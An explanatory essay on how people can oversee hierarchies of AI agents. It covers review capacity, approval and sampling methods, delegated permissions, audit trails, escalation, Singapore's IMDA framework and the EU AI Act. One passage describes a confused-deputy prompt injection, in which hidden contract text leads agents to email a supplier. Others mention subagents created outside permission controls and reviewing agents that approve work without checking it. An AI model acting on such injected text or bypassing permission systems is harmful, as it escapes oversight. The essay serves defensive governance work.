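News about AI and management often mixes up agents that manage other agents with agents that take over the work of human managers. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*, cites a Korn Ferry survey in which about 41% of 15,000 professionals said their companies had cut management layers in the previous year. That figure doesn't show how many of the cuts were related to AI. Where AI is the reason, the agents mostly take over scheduling, reporting and passing information between people, which doesn't require them to manage other agents.

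Such cuts can also remove potential overseers, such as internal auditors, whose jobs involve a lot of checking. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that most of those cut in a recent round of layoffs were "measurers", a group in which he included middle managers, legal staff and internal auditors.

In a third case, people manage agents. In *AI is already upending the corporate org chart* (Nolan, 2025), a McKinsey partner describes a client where two or three people can manage 50 to 100 agents, or about 17 to 50 each. It is unclear how much of the agents' work those people check.

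*Nine AI Agents, One Human in Charge* (Gölles, 2026) describes a small hierarchy of people and agents. An agent called Charly assigns work to other agents, which prepare meetings, draft quotes and follow up on sales, while only Gölles talks to customers. With nine agents, one person can still approve everything that leaves the business.

### Five hundred decisions an hour

Suppose one person oversees ten manager agents with ten workers each, and every worker makes five consequential decisions an hour. The workers then make 10 × 10 × 5 = 500 decisions an hour, not counting the managers' own. If a proper check takes three minutes, one person can check 20 decisions an hour, or 4%, and checking all 500 would take 25 people.

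To compare ways of using those 20 checks, suppose that five of the 500 decisions are wrong and that the person recognises every wrong decision they check properly.

| Method | What happens in an hour | Wrong decisions properly checked | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | The person checks 20 while 480 wait, or gives each about 7 seconds | 0.2 on average, or none | Anything a glance doesn't reveal, unless most work stops |
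| Approve risky actions | A rule selects 20 | 2, if the rule selects two of the five | Mistakes that look routine |
| Sample at random | The person checks 20, often after the event | 0.2 on average | Most one-off mistakes |
| Let other agents review | They flag 29, and the person checks 20 of those | 2.8 on average | Mistakes that workers and reviewers share, and flags nobody has time for |

Having a person approve every action is safe only if the work really waits for the check. Otherwise people start approving by habit. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends tracking how often people overrule agents and how long they take to review, since few refusals or very quick answers may be signs of rubber-stamping. But if 99% of an agent's decisions are correct, a perfect reviewer would also approve 99% of them.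 Inserting a few known errors and checking whether reviewers catch them would distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones better than the refusal rate would.

Whether people can keep up with approving only the risky actions depends on how many there are. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, sorts its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone can undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. An agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, automatically. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and people handle the remaining 10% themselves. If the 500 hourly decisions divided the same way, 150 an hour would need approval, seven and a half times what one person can check, and people would have to make another 50 themselves.

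A rule about risky actions can also miss the most important decision. In the three-supplier example, writing "increases capped at 3%" looks like harmless note-taking, so a rule that flags payments and outgoing e-mails wouldn't catch it.

Random sampling is better at finding recurring faults than one-off mistakes. A 4% sample has a 4% chance of including a single mistake, but an 87% chance (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) of including at least one instance of a fault that affects 50 decisions. Sampling therefore suits work that people can correct later, which is why Dayos audits a sample of its automated tickets. A bad e-mail to Cedar couldn't be recalled even if an audit later found it.

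Agents can read all 500 decisions. If they catch 80% of the wrong ones and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones, as in the table, they produce four real warnings and about 25 false ones. If reviewers and workers run on the same model and share half their blind spots, the real warnings drop to two, and the person would have time to check about 1.5 of them. These figures also depend on the reviewing agents checking the work properly, and the software teams in Shen and colleagues' experiment often approved work without doing so.

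Because the methods miss different things, a person might sensibly use 15 checks on actions that nobody can undo and five on a random sample, and have a different model review the rest. Using fewer agents would also help. At the ratios in the McKinsey example, one person's agents would make 83 to 250 decisions an hour, and the person could check 8% to 24% of them.

Even these figures overestimate people. Managers in the Wiles experiment who thought they were using an AI tool averaged only 0.48 on the accuracy score. Better agents may make it harder to stay attentive. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on why companies may find it harder and more expensive to motivate overseers as AI becomes more reliable. In the example, someone sampling at random finds a mistake about every five hours. If agents made a tenth as many mistakes,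 finding one would take about 50 hours, more than a normal working week.

### Permissions that narrow on the way down

Restricting what agents can do reduces the number of decisions that need a person. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, argue that an agent handing on part of a task should pass on only the access that this part requires. If P is the set of things each party can do, then

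P(worker) ⊆ P(manager) ⊆ P(person)

where ⊆ means that the set on the left contains nothing missing from the set on the right. An attacker who takes control of an intern with read-only access to Cedar's contract can't use it to delete the company's purchasing archive. IMDA likewise advises that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

Taken literally, the rule conflicts with giving every agent as little access as possible. In the three-supplier example, the specialists can open all three contracts, but the manager can open only the specialists' reports. Under the rule, the manager would need access to the contracts just to grant that access to the specialists. One solution is to separate the right to use something from the right to grant it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "meta-permissions" that control what an agent may grant, so a harness could let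 the manager assign a contract to a specialist without letting the manager open it.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a scheme in which each grant of authority comes from a human owner, expires at a set time, and can end early if the agent misbehaves. Tomašev and colleagues would cancel permissions along the whole chain when a monitoring system detects suspicious behaviour. Otherwise, workers could keep carrying out a manager's last orders after it had been stopped.

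All of this works only if agents can't bypass the system that issues permissions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes legal controls for agents, acknowledges that its limit on permissions doesn't apply to a subagent created outside its framework. Services that check credentials would refuse such a subagent, but other services might not.

Narrow permissions also don't prevent one agent from misusing another's access. Security researchers call an agent tricked into misusing its access a *confused deputy*. Suppose text hidden in Cedar's contract leads an intern to write "confirm the notice period with Cedar" in its report. The intern has no e-mail tool, but the terms specialist does. If that tool accepts any address, the specialist might send the message without either agent exceeding its permissions.

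Gölles's experience shows that it matters where limits on agents are set. For the first seven weeks, every limit on the nine agents was a sentence in a prompt. Gölles then added rules that block forbidden actions, but relies most on limits set in outside systems. For example, the agents can put drafts in Gölles's mailbox, but the mail system does not let them send email.

### Records that lead back to an instruction

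If the specialist did e-mail Cedar, a useful record would link the message to the agent that sent it, the order that agent was following, the manager's brief behind that order, and the officer's original request. It would also show which permission the agent used and who, if anyone, approved the message. The company could then see that the ban on contacting suppliers was in the officer's request but missing from the manager's brief.

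IMDA recommends giving every agent its own verifiable identity and recording whether it acts independently or for a particular user. Tomašev and colleagues want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom. Such a record is harder to keep when agents belong to different companies, since a contractor may not want its client to inspect its subcontractors. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent check the agent directly below it, sign a report on that agent's work, and pass the report up. The client then has to trust the contractor's checking, because a signature proves who wrote the report but not that it is accurate.

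Common technical standards don't solve this yet. A2A, a protocol for agents from different makers to give one another tasks, lets an agent keep its plans, tools and prompts private. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that this protects a company's methods but makes it harder to verify work and assign liability. They expect real use will need fuller records than the protocol guarantees.

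Even complete records need interpretation, and the AI judges in Chen and colleagues' study usually failed to find the decisive step in them.

An approval also has to apply to one specific version of the work. In Gölles's system, an agent prepares a price quote with a *checksum*, a short code calculated from the quote's contents. Once Gölles approves the quote, a separate program enters it in the company's records only if the checksum still matches, so no agent can alter it in between. A voice message from Gölles can order an agent to prepare something but never counts as approval to send it.

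### When an agent has to stop and ask

Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for long delegation chains. These are points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens below it or stop and ask the person at the top for renewed authority.

The first option makes sense between companies, because a firm that supplies an agent can promise to pay for its mistakes and insure itself against them. It changes little inside one company, which bears the loss whichever of its agents accepts liability, so the only meaningful firebreak for the purchasing officer's agents is to stop and ask.

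IMDA lists situations that may call for human approval: high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that users set themselves. It recommends keeping approval requests short and making the risk clear, and perhaps asking the person to justify their decision in writing when the risk is high. If the person is unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default. Similarly, if one of Gölles's agents gets no answer within ten minutes, it saves its progress and resumes when the answer arrives.

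The threshold for escalation has to fit the time people have to respond. If each of the 100 workers in the oversight example asked one question an hour, the person would receive five times as many as they could properly answer. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this leads to *alarm fatigue*, where people get so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them. They suggest letting routine work pass and demanding more thought from the overseer only when the stakes or the uncertainty rise. No system of this kind can guarantee that the overseer will think carefully. *Law at the Speed of AI* accepts that its design would record a careless approval and attribute it to the person who gave it, but wouldn't prevent it.

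### What official rules require

Singapore's IMDA published the first version of its framework in January 2026 and a revised one in May, as guidance rather than law. IMDA prefers limits in code to limits in prompts and recommends testing whether human oversight still works over time. It is less strict than Wiles about naming a responsible person. An agent's identity may be linked to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Tracing a department or supervising agent to a person takes another step, although IMDA maintains that organisations and the people who oversee agents remain accountable.

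Article 14 of the EU AI Act will legally require human oversight of *high-risk* systems, a category that includes many used in hiring. These systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). A hierarchy of agents that shortlists job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that compares supply contracts probably wouldn't.

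The requirement doesn't apply yet. The rules for many high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that delayed them and are now in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products such as machinery and medical devices.

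The Act sets no general ratio of people to agents and no minimum share of decisions to check. For certain biometric identification systems, however, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* explains that providers of any high-risk system must enable overseers to be aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. That awareness may help an overseer who has three minutes for each decision, but it is unlikely to help much when they have seven seconds. Whether checking 4% of decisions counts as effective oversight will depend on the risks involved and on how regulators and courts interpret the Article.

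### Whether layers make responsibility clearer

One argument for hierarchy is that every worker has a single boss, so an action can be traced back through a short chain of orders. In the example with 100 workers, there are two orders to read, the person's to the manager and the manager's to the worker. In a flat team of 100 agents that all read one another's messages, any of the other 99 might have influenced the action. Tomašev and colleagues add a rule that an agent stays accountable for its whole task, including any part it subcontracts. If agent A delegates a task to B, B subcontracts it to C, and C's work causes A a loss, A holds B liable and B seeks compensation from C.

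They also give the opposing argument that a long chain of delegation can create an "accountability vacuum", because the agent's final action may be far removed from what the user wanted and the user can't be expected to audit agents several layers down.

Both claims can be true. A hierarchy with good records makes it easier to find who gave an order, but extra layers can make it harder to find someone who could have prevented the harm. If the specialist writes to Cedar, the records lead to the manager agent that left out the ban, but the company can't discipline that agent. It has to ask which person wrote the agent's standing instructions, who gave the specialist an unrestricted e-mail tool, and whether the officer could have seen the brief before it went out.

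Companies can answer some of these questions in advance. In IMDA's account of a report-writing system at PwC Singapore, one person or team owns the system's use and remains accountable for it. Another team advises on risks and controls, a third builds and monitors the agents, and the specialists who use the drafts must review them. Each duty goes to people who can carry it out, though they could still argue over who is responsible for a mistake that involves two duties.

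The best evidence on how people behave only weakly supports the worry about obscurity. In the Wiles experiment, some managers assigned themselves less responsibility when the AI had a job title, even though they had the final say. The experiment had one AI worker and no AI managers, so it can't show whether more layers would shift responsibility further away from people.

Naming a person responsible for every agent would settle whom to call, but People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* argues that a name on paper does less than companies expect. In the oversight example, one person answers for all 500 decisions an hour but has seen only 20 of them. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *moral crumple zone* for an arrangement where a person is blamed for outcomes they couldn't really control. To avoid this, the person needs the authority to cut the number of agents,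 take away a tool or stop the work, and enough free time to notice when one of those is necessary.
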